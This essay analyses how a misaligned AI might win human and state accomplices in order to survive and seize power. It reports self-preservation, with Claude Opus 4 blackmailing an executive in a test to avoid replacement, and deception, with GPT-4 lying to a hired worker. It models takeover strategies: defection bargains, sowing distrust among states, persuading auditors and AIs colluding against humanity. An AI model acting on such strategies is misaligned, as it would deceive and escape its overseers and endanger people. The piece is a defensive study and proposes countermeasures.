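A misaligned AI that wanted to survive discovery and hold on to power would probably need human accomplices, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked entirely through computers and needed none. Robots still can't do much skilled physical work, such as fitting out a server room or repairing a power line. An AI is not a legal person, so it cannot own property or sign a lease in its own name. Employees have the passwords and the authority to approve purchases or switch off safeguards. An AI might also need politicians, journalists or experts to argue against shutting it down.

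Karnofsky points out on Cold Takes that a site rented by human allies would officially be human property, which would make it hard for authorities to detect the danger and respond. He also thinks AIs could need less human help if they hid on a company's servers while appearing to do its work. Better robots would reduce that need further. Recruitment therefore matters most while an AI can plan a takeover but still depends on people to carry it out.

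Helpers may know very little about what they are serving. A courier might think the client is a person, while an office worker might know that the instructions come from an AI but assume it is acting for its owner. Helpers knowingly take an AI's side only if they know it is pursuing aims its developers would reject. Almost all the evidence so far concerns people who did not know what they were helping, or AIs that had no such aims.

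### Pay and promises of power

The best-known case of an AI misleading a hired worker comes from early 2023, when the group that later became METR tested GPT-4 before its release. The model asked a worker on the job site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to block automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher carried out the model's instructions by hand and gave it some hints, so the test showed that GPT-4 could lie to a worker but not that it could find and hire one unaided. Today's models are far more capable, and the test is now mainly of historical interest.

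RentAHuman, a website where AI agents can hire people, opened in February 2026. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reports that workers list their skills and location, and agents assign them tasks and pay in digital currency, but it describes the site as probably a joke. According to the founder's profile at Y Combinator, a start-up investor, the site had 500,000 users within two weeks.

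In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined the 303 jobs publicly listed on 20 February. The median pay was $25, and the jobs had attracted 50,953 applications. About a third were posted through channels meant for software, although people can use those channels too. The site's data described nearly every employer as human, including all those that used the software channels, so applicants could not reliably tell who or what was hiring them.

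Many people will therefore apply to work for an employer they know nothing about. There is much less evidence that agents get useful work done this way. The site listed only 37 of the jobs as completed, and 35 of those had no record of a hired worker. One of the researchers did a trivial task, following an Instagram page, and was never paid. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer earned nothing either.

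A fraud run by humans is better evidence that money can buy the use of a legal identity and a physical address. Christina Chapman kept company laptops in her Arizona home so that North Korean IT workers could pretend to be in the United States. The scheme ran for about three years, placed workers at more than 300 companies and earned about $17 million. An American court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in 2025. Much like an AI, her clients could do the work remotely but could not appear in person or use their own names.

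Nobody has documented a case of someone helping an AI because it promised them power. Diarmait and Mir Jafar show that people will take great risks for a throne, but both men could see that their allies had armies.

### Belief, attachment and fear

In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, became convinced that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. He went to the press and, by his own account, found the chatbot a lawyer. Google put him on leave and later dismissed him. LaMDA was far too limited to have planned any of this, and Lemoine acted openly, for what he considered moral reasons. His case shows that an insider can risk a good job for an AI simply because he believes it is sentient.

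Some people would go further and accept AI as humanity's successor. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, has argued that people should prepare for this succession instead of resisting it. Accepting succession is very different from helping an AI deceive its developers, but a misaligned AI could present itself as the successor these people hope for. Karnofsky accepts that AIs may deserve rights, but he expects that AIs able to defeat people would run the world by whatever goals they happened to have, which might include nothing humans value.

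Attachment to an AI has led many more people to act than belief has, though only in small ways. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users who described the old model as a friend or partner protested, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI withdrew it from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day, though that could still be several hundred thousand people. Thousands signed petitions to keep it, even though families had by then sued OpenAI, alleging that the model had contributed to suicides.

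There is no sign that GPT-4o organised these campaigns, and signing a petition takes almost no effort. But users got a company to reverse a decision about a model, at least for six months. A misaligned model with equally devoted users might stay in use longer in the same way, without asking them to campaign, because its developer would face an outcry for withdrawing it and might have only ambiguous evidence of danger to justify the decision.

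Research on whether AIs could recruit people through fear has tested whether AIs make threats, but not how people respond to them. In 2025 Anthropic gave models from several developers access to the emails of an invented company. In one version, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and no real person received a threat. Human criminals extort money from strangers online, and the FBI receives tens of thousands of complaints a year about threats to publish sexual images. Those complaints also show that many victims go to the authorities, which would be disastrous for an AI that needed secrecy.

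### Help from people who do not know

A Russian propaganda campaign in Latin America, run by people rather than an AI, is an instructive recent case of unwitting help. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes the campaign, which aimed mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its operators ran a body called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in the region. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they controlled it through an invented person and hired local people to do research. OpenAI concluded that these employees "had no idea that they were working for a Russian operation".

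The employees wrote much of what the centre published, apparently genuine research that made the centre look respectable. The operators could not easily have created that appearance from Russia. The operators used ChatGPT for supporting work, such as forging leaked documents. According to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026), they also used it to translate material and write reports for their superiors, and they tricked schools into holding events that could serve as propaganda.

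OpenAI's conclusion about the employees is an inference, but a plausible one, because somebody hired to study migration has little reason to investigate who is paying for the study. Managing such staff from abroad mostly means writing messages, setting tasks and reading results, all of which AI agents can do. Nobody has shown that an AI could run a front like this for months, and deal with banks, tax offices and employees who want to meet the director, without a person behind it.

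Political cover may not require any recruits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* describes a supposed institute, apparently part of another Russian operation, that listed at least three of the Council's current and former experts as affiliates, though none of them had heard of it.

### How persuasive AI has become

An AI that wanted people to help it knowingly would have to persuade them. Kobi Hackenburg, of Oxford University and Britain's AI Security Institute, has led several of the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In the biggest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points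 for models told simply to be persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one point. Between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later.

That experiment also suggests that persuasive AI will be hard to confine to a few companies. The researchers had a small open-weight model generate at least twelve replies each time and used the one that a second model rated most persuasive. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with a version of GPT-4o. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

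Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared AI with skilled people. Across four experiments they collected 18,978 conversations, all in writing. The table shows how far each group of people moved opinions, and how much further AI moved them:

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
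| **Members of the public** | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **Top performers in a persuasion tournament** | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **Professional canvassers** | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **Elite debaters** | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| **Elite debaters after coaching with the AI** | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart.

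Among the people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An AI that needed someone's help for a year would probably have to keep talking to them, which is easy for a chatbot they use every day.

Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions after a conversation of about seven minutes. Talking to a persuasive AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The AI versions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already sympathised with the cause. If this holds for more serious acts, people who already distrust governments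 or care deeply about an AI are more likely to be recruited than the average citizen.

These were small acts by people who were paid to take part. In the comparison with canvassers, the AI persuaded people to give Save the Children about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than a control group gave, while the canvassers persuaded people to give 7 pence more. That is an impressive margin, but we can infer little from it about whether anyone would commit a crime for an AI.

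### Why helpers might fail an AI

Helpers who carry out physical tasks risk being noticed. American prosecutors allege that agents of Russia recruited a man named Igor D'iu over Telegram and sent him to spy on employees of a defence technology company in California. According to Miller, in *Russian Accused of Surveilling US Tech Company Over Its Support of Ukraine*, they sent him money and instructions and told him the work was for "the Motherland". Martin (2026), in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow*, reports that one employee, pursued for nearly 30 miles, sought help from a police patrol car. The recruiters never had to meet D'iu, if the charges are true, but the authorities still arrested him in October 2026, a few months after he entered the country.

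The risk of exposure grows quickly with the number of people who know the plan. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance a year of telling the authorities, independently of the others. Ten people would have a 45 per cent chance of exposing the plan within three years (1 − 0.98³⁰), and a hundred would be almost certain to. If only three of the hundred know the plan, the chance falls to 17 per cent, although the other 97 might still notice something odd and report it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb. The public learned of it only in August 1945, but a few people who knew had already passed secrets to the Soviet Union.

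Paying helpers and checking their work both leave records. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 981 advertisements from May 2026, nearly all on RentAHuman, and notes that workers may have to reveal their identity or location to prove they have done a job. That proof would also help investigators.

An AI could avoid a trail of payments by promising a reward after it had won, but nobody could make it pay. Suppose it offers an engineer $10 million. If the engineer gives it a 10 per cent chance of taking over and a 20 per cent chance of then keeping its word, the promise is worth $200,000 on average, and the engineer would risk prison by helping. Mir Jafar had a signed treaty with the East India Company and still lost his throne when the Company preferred somebody else. Payment in advance is more convincing but easier to trace.

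### Which obstacles would weaken

As companies let AI agents manage projects and spend money, an AI's request to rent storage or order equipment will seem less strange, and the payment will be one of thousands like it. Few people had worked for an AI in February, but by May RentAHuman's data openly labelled some employers as agents or bots. A more capable AI would also make fewer mistakes in front of its helpers and could do more of the work itself, so fewer people would need to know anything about what it was doing.

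The people who already work with the AI every day may have the access most useful to it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use its powers of persuasion on the people assigned to audit it. It might succeed by giving them a series of reasonable-sounding explanations for odd results, without winning them over to its cause.

A more capable AI's promises are no easier to enforce, and it needs its helpers less once it has won, so they have even less reason to trust it. But people who think it will win anyway may help it out of fear, much as Bavaria changed sides when Napoleon's defeat began to look likely.

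Reaching more people is also of limited use to an AI, because it does not know which of them would help. If one person in 100,000 would knowingly help, an AI that talks to 500 million people has 5,000 potential recruits, but an open appeal to find them would produce millions of witnesses. Investigators can use AI too, for example to find unusual patterns in payments. Platforms could check who is behind an account, or limit the length and speed of an AI's messages. In the experiment, those limits removed the AI's advantage over debaters.

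### Whether people would stay once they knew

Nobody has measured how many people would keep helping an AI after learning that its aims were hostile to other people. The persuasion experiments used ordinary political causes and a children's charity. Some jobs on RentAHuman served purposes that the workers could not see, such as fraud, but Mehta and Deshkumar studied the advertisements, not how workers reacted if they found out. The campaigners for GPT-4o kept supporting it after hearing serious accusations against it, but they did not believe they were helping an enemy, and mostly disputed the accusations or thought the benefits outweighed the harm.

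Researchers could safely study part of this by hiring people for harmless work, revealing halfway through that the employer was an AI that had lied about its purpose, and counting how many resigned, stayed or reported it. They could vary the pay and how long each person had been talking to the AI. The experiment could not reproduce the fear of a system that seemed likely to win, and people might behave better if they suspected researchers were watching.

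How governments should respond to a takeover attempt depends partly on why people are helping the AI. If most helpers were unwitting and would stop once they knew, a prompt and believable public warning could lead much of the AI's workforce to quit within days. A warning would have less effect on people who helped out of fear or devotion, and it might not work on anyone if rival governments contradicted each other about whether the danger was real.

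## Why a state or company might side with an AI against its rivals

A government could do far more for a misaligned AI than any number of couriers and office workers, because it has power stations, factories and an army, and can tell its police not to investigate. In the 2023 podcast episode *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Shulman, who researches the risks of advanced AI, whether people could coordinate against an AI. Shulman thought it plausible that rival human factions would do much of the AI's work for it.

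### What an AI could offer a government

Suppose the United States leads in AI and one of its systems has escaped control. Shulman imagines the system asking a country that has fallen behind, such as North Korea, Russia or China, for workers, server farms and the means to build robots. In return, it would provide technology to help the country catch up. Some of the benefits would be immediate and easy to check. The AI could add that if the government refuses, the leading powers will pull further ahead or someone else will accept the offer.

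An AI could also make threats. If it could produce a biological weapon, it could deter an attack on its data centres much as a nuclear state deters an invasion, and it could offer to spare those who cooperated. It might threaten leaders personally. Shulman thinks an AI that could greatly improve its allies' weapons and intelligence would not need many allies, because other states might soon find those allies too dangerous to attack.

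Patel doubted that any government would be "stupid enough" to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman replied that the AI would have plenty of arguments. It could say that it had never agreed to human rule, that it was not hostile, and that treating its partners well would require little of it. Some of this might be true, and a government that expected to lose everything to a rival might risk helping the AI.

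A gift such as a missile that hits its target would be evidence of the AI's competence but not that it will keep its word, and Shulman warns in the same interview that systems designed by AI could contain hidden weaknesses. He also sees bargaining mainly as a route for an AI that moves early, because one that had secretly gained control of the world's computers could wait while rival states built automated armies for it. No government is publicly known to have received such an offer.

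### A model of divide and conquer

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents a mathematical model of why people who share a threat fail to unite against it. The model's two sides are a movement of people who want to restrict AI to helping human workers and a movement of people who want companies to be free to replace those workers with it.

The first movement has m parts and the second has n. They fight a series of battles, and each victory moves the front by one part until one movement has lost everything. If s is the second movement's total strength divided by the first's, the odds that the first wins any battle are n to sm, because splitting a movement makes each part weaker. Its chance of winning the whole conflict is

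W = (1 − k^m) / (1 − k^(m+n)), where k = sm/n

(When k is 1, the chance is m/(m + n).) These are the results against an undivided opponent:

| | First movement undivided | In two parts | In three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Opponent a quarter as strong** | 80% | 86% | 85% |
| **Opponent twice as strong** | 33% | 24% | 17% |

Division helps a little against the weak opponent, because a movement in several parts can lose a battle and keep fighting. Splitting into three parts cuts the chance of winning against the strong opponent by half. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is always best if the opponent is strong enough.

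Members then vote on whether to unite. Uniting requires a sacrifice from each member, and a single veto prevents it. A member agrees only if the increase in the chance of winning, multiplied by the value it places on victory, exceeds its sacrifice. If uniting raises the chance from 17 to 33 per cent and a member values victory at 100, it will sacrifice about 17 at most. Members refuse if they care little about the future, underestimate the harm they would suffer by losing, or think the opponent is either unbeatable or harmless. Those who expect to gain from the opponent's victory, whom Park and Tegmark call collaborationists, would veto unity even if it required no sacrifice.

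The AI does nothing in this model. The model treats being a collaborationist as a fixed opinion, but an AI that could bargain might pay members to become collaborationists. Letting a single member veto is also too pessimistic for states, since two of them can form an alliance without the third. Park and Tegmark's evidence is quotations from industry leaders and examples of corporate campaigns and battles, which illustrate the theory but hardly test it.

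### How one defection leads to another

Suppose three states that fight together have a 70 per cent chance of defeating an AI and would share the world equally afterwards. Each can expect 0.7 × 1/3, or about 0.23, of the world. The AI promises one of them half the world if it changes sides, and with that state's help the AI would win with probability 0.8. If q is the chance that the AI would then keep its promise, the state can expect 0.8 × 0.5 × q, or 0.4q, from defecting. That is more than 0.23 only if q exceeds about 0.58, so a state that thinks the AI has an even chance of keeping its word should stay loyal.

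Once one state has left, the other two have only a 20 per cent chance of winning, so each can expect 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 of the world. The AI now offers one of them a quarter. With two states on its side, the AI would be nearly certain to win, so joining is worth about 0.25q, where q is the probability that the AI keeps its promise. This is more than 0.1 if q exceeds 0.4. The state that sensibly refused half the world earlier now does better to accept a quarter, even though it trusts the AI no more than before.

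Nobody has to defect for this to happen. Suppose a state believes there is a probability f that one of the others has secretly accepted the AI's offer, and suppose two defectors would be promised a quarter each. Staying loyal is then worth 0.23(1 − f) + 0.1f, and defecting is worth 0.4q(1 − f) + 0.25qf.

| Chance that the AI keeps its promise | Defecting pays if the chance that another state has defected exceeds |
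|---|---|
| **45%** | 81% |
| **50%** | 57% |
| **55%** | 26% |

So the AI can gain as much by making states suspect each other as by making them trust it. It might spread a rumour, or truthfully tell each government that it is also talking to the others. If two states with q at 50 per cent both defect, each can expect 0.125 and the third almost nothing, whereas all three could have expected 0.23 each if neither had defected.

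States that cared only about their people's survival would not necessarily be more loyal. Suppose everyone survives a human victory, and only the AI's partners survive an AI victory, provided it keeps its promise, which has probability q. Staying loyal then gives a 0.7 chance of survival and defecting first gives 0.8q + 0.2, so defecting first is better only if q is above 0.625, slightly more than before. But once one state has defected, staying loyal gives the next state a 0.2 chance of survival, while joining the AI gives it a chance of q. The second state should therefore join even if it thinks the AI is three times as likely to betray it as to spare it.

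An alliance is much safer if it does not depend on any one member. If the two remaining states still had an even chance of winning, the first state to defect would gain only if q exceeded 0.93. The AI also has a commitment problem, since a state could take its technology and then help the alliance anyway.

### Leaders who think the AI is theirs

The least realistic part of the example may be that the defector knows the AI has its own goals. Nobody knowingly makes such a bargain in *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In the darker of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has made its AI safe, and the US government trusts the system too. A Chinese company, DeepCent, has also built a misaligned AI. Fearing each other, both countries build factories and robots under AI control, and the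 AIs then cooperate and kill everyone.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, explains that by this point in the scenario the two projects hold so much power that a deal between them excludes the rest of the world. (He also says that he and his co-authors expected events to move somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.) Both governments have armed an AI against a rival without accepting an offer from it. A leader who regards an AI as a tool doesn't consider whether it will keep a promise, which has the same effect as setting q at 1.

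A company might notice in time that its AI was withholding good ideas for defence. In the discussion under that post, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought suggested that a company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive technologies and ask human experts for a separate list. An AI that missed a great idea would look suspicious. Kokotajlo expected people to disagree about what such a gap meant. He pointed out that the public does not conclude that OpenAI is evil whenever it neglects a reform that outside experts favour. Another researcher, Lukas Finnveden, answered that a company whose whole staff wanted these defences would have far more influence over its AI than a few campaigners have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo accepted this, but he had been imagining a company whose leaders trusted the AI and worried about China, and where only a few junior employees had doubts.

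Davidson, Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described a different danger in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups. A handful of people, such as a head of government or a company's executives, could seize power using AI that obeys them. Most coups need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse, but obedient AI could replace them. The three also warned that somebody could build secret loyalties into systems that an army or government later came to depend on.

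Outsiders might not be able to tell a coup from an AI takeover, and even the plotters could be wrong about which one they were part of. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that states will demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Other countries could fear a very powerful AI loyal to a rival as much as a misaligned one. If those countries warned that the AI had escaped control, its owners might think the warning was a trick to disarm them.

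### Why AIs might prefer each other to people

Kokotajlo was replying to Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who thought *AI 2027* underestimated how well people could defend themselves. Buterin hoped that many local authorities would run the world's physical security and that no single AI would control them all. Finnveden replied, much as Karnofsky had argued, that if separate AI systems were all misaligned, they might cooperate against humanity and then divide what they gained.

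Davidson asked why AIs would collude with each other rather than with some human group, since people could openly offer a reward to an AI that reported the others. Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that an AI with two rivals might prefer humanity's promise of 80 per cent of the future to a three-way split with the other AIs.

Finnveden thought people were unlikely to credibly offer so much, and that once AIs were capable enough, people could not tell which of them were lying about the others. Davidson replied that people have courts and laws to back their promises, whereas AIs plotting a takeover are showing each other that they lie and break rules. An AI with modest wants might also accept a small reward, which a few people could provide without asking the rest of humanity. But Finnveden expected the AIs to try to ensure that each kept some bargaining power after the takeover, rather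 than rely on promises. He also thought it less than 50 per cent likely that people would make a generous offer, even if it would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that very capable AIs would eventually learn to make useful deals and that people might not.

Thane Ruthenis went further and argued that humanity could never make a real deal with a superintelligence, because people could not enforce it and the AI would rig any tool it gave them to check its compliance.

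The July attack on Hugging Face offers little support for Davidson, since none of the agents alerted people, though nobody had offered them anything for doing so. A deal that turns AIs against each other could also divide people. If an AI gave one government evidence against other AIs in exchange for protection, that government would gain a powerful adviser and have a reason to hide it from its rivals.

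### Deals that people might offer

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) proposes offering deals to AIs before they are strong enough to take over. A schemer is an AI that hides its misaligned goals and quietly sabotages safety work. An early schemer has no more than about a 1 per cent chance of gaining much control over the future, and its developer will soon replace it with a stronger system that may have different goals. It could help that successor, but the successor doesn't exist yet and so can't agree to give anything in return. If the AI values control of the future at 100, its 1 per cent chance is worth 1. A promised reward of 4 would be better even if the AI thought people were only 30 per cent likely to deliver it, because the promise would still be worth 1.2.

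In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report security flaws. Because an AI cannot sign a legally binding contract, the developer would pay a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until better tools could show whether the AI had kept the deal. Redwood Research loosely compares the AI to someone in a besieged city who is considering betraying it, and notes that conquerors have not always rewarded traitors.

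The AI might not believe the offer, because developers often tell models false things in tests and a model normally forgets a negotiation that the company remembers. Redwood Research also thinks people might break more promises in a tense period with several competing developers, which is when they would most need an AI to trust them.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose changing the law instead. An AI is currently its developer's property, and a developer that found it misaligned would want to shut it down or retrain it. A misaligned AI therefore has reason to attack first, and people who foresee this have reason to attack before it does. Suppose each side gets 3,000 from peace, 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent, nothing if it stays peaceful and is attacked, and 1,000 if both attack. These payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma. A contract not to destroy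 each other would not help, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for harm, so that people and AIs could make many small trades that courts can enforce. If the prospect of future trade raised the value of peace to 6,000 for each side, they would be in an assurance game, in which neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent but each would still attack if it expected an attack.

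Some experts worry that giving AIs legal rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous one. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) replies that the law could balance an AI's rights against human safety, as it already does when human rights conflict. That seems workable in ordinary cases, but in an emergency there may be no time for a court hearing.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) argues for a more basic limit on trade. An AI that does not care about people will give up no more for their cooperation than it gains from it. If it could produce 95 per cent as much without them, it would give up at most 5 per cent of its resources to keep them working. People could demand more only if they could also damage the AI, and the same damage matters less to an AI as it becomes more productive. Trade would then protect people only while AIs still needed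 them.

### Who could sign for humanity

Nobody can make a promise that binds every state and company. A developer can pay an AI from its own funds but cannot stop a government from seizing it. A government can pass a law, but its successor can repeal it and other countries can ignore it. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) treats "the human authorities" as a single player that either trusts an AI or attacks it first. But several governments could attack, and as with containment, the more governments there are, the less likely they are to all keep their word.

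How much this matters depends on what the AI wants. If it wants money, or computing time for a harmless project, it needs only one reliable provider, which is why the foundation might work. But an AI that wants to be safe from attack needs a promise from everyone who could attack it.

Competing to sell to an AI would usually weaken the human side. Mohseni shows that if an AI can buy the same thing from several identical groups, none of them ends up better off than it would have been without a deal. Suppose an AI would pay up to 30 for a site with enough electricity, and any of three states could provide one at a cost of 5. Together the states could ask for nearly 30, but if they competed, they would undercut each other until the price was barely above 5. They could avoid this by selling jointly, but that requires the same unity as a defence.

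Competition between AIs would help people for the same reason. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) discusses hypothetical superintelligences that live off what people produce. If people can move from one to another, each has reason to take less so that people stay. This protection disappears if people cannot leave, or if the AIs agree not to compete.

One possible advantage of rival human offers is that an AI that distrusted its own developer could confess to another company or government. But it could also accept whichever offer had the fewest conditions. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AIs permanent ownership of their weights and the computers they need, partly on the grounds that the law would then protect them from each other as well as from people. If only one country did this, it might attract AIs that other countries were trying to shut down.

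Better ways of making promises believable would not solve the problem by themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make credible commitments can also be used for extortion, because it makes threats more believable too. In the example of the three states, an AI that could prove it would keep its word would raise q to 1, and each state would do better to defect even if it was sure the others were loyal. The AI could use the same proof to support a settlement with all three states, but it would have little reason to offer one while it could win over each state separately.

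Mohseni thinks people should arrange binding commitments with AIs while people can still halt the development of more independent systems. In the same period, governments could commit to tell each other about any approach from an AI. They could also set up a common fund to reward any AI that exposed a plot, whichever country it told. An AI would then have less to gain by playing one government off against another. Such an agreement should be easiest to reach now, before any government has an offer from an AI that it would have to turn down.
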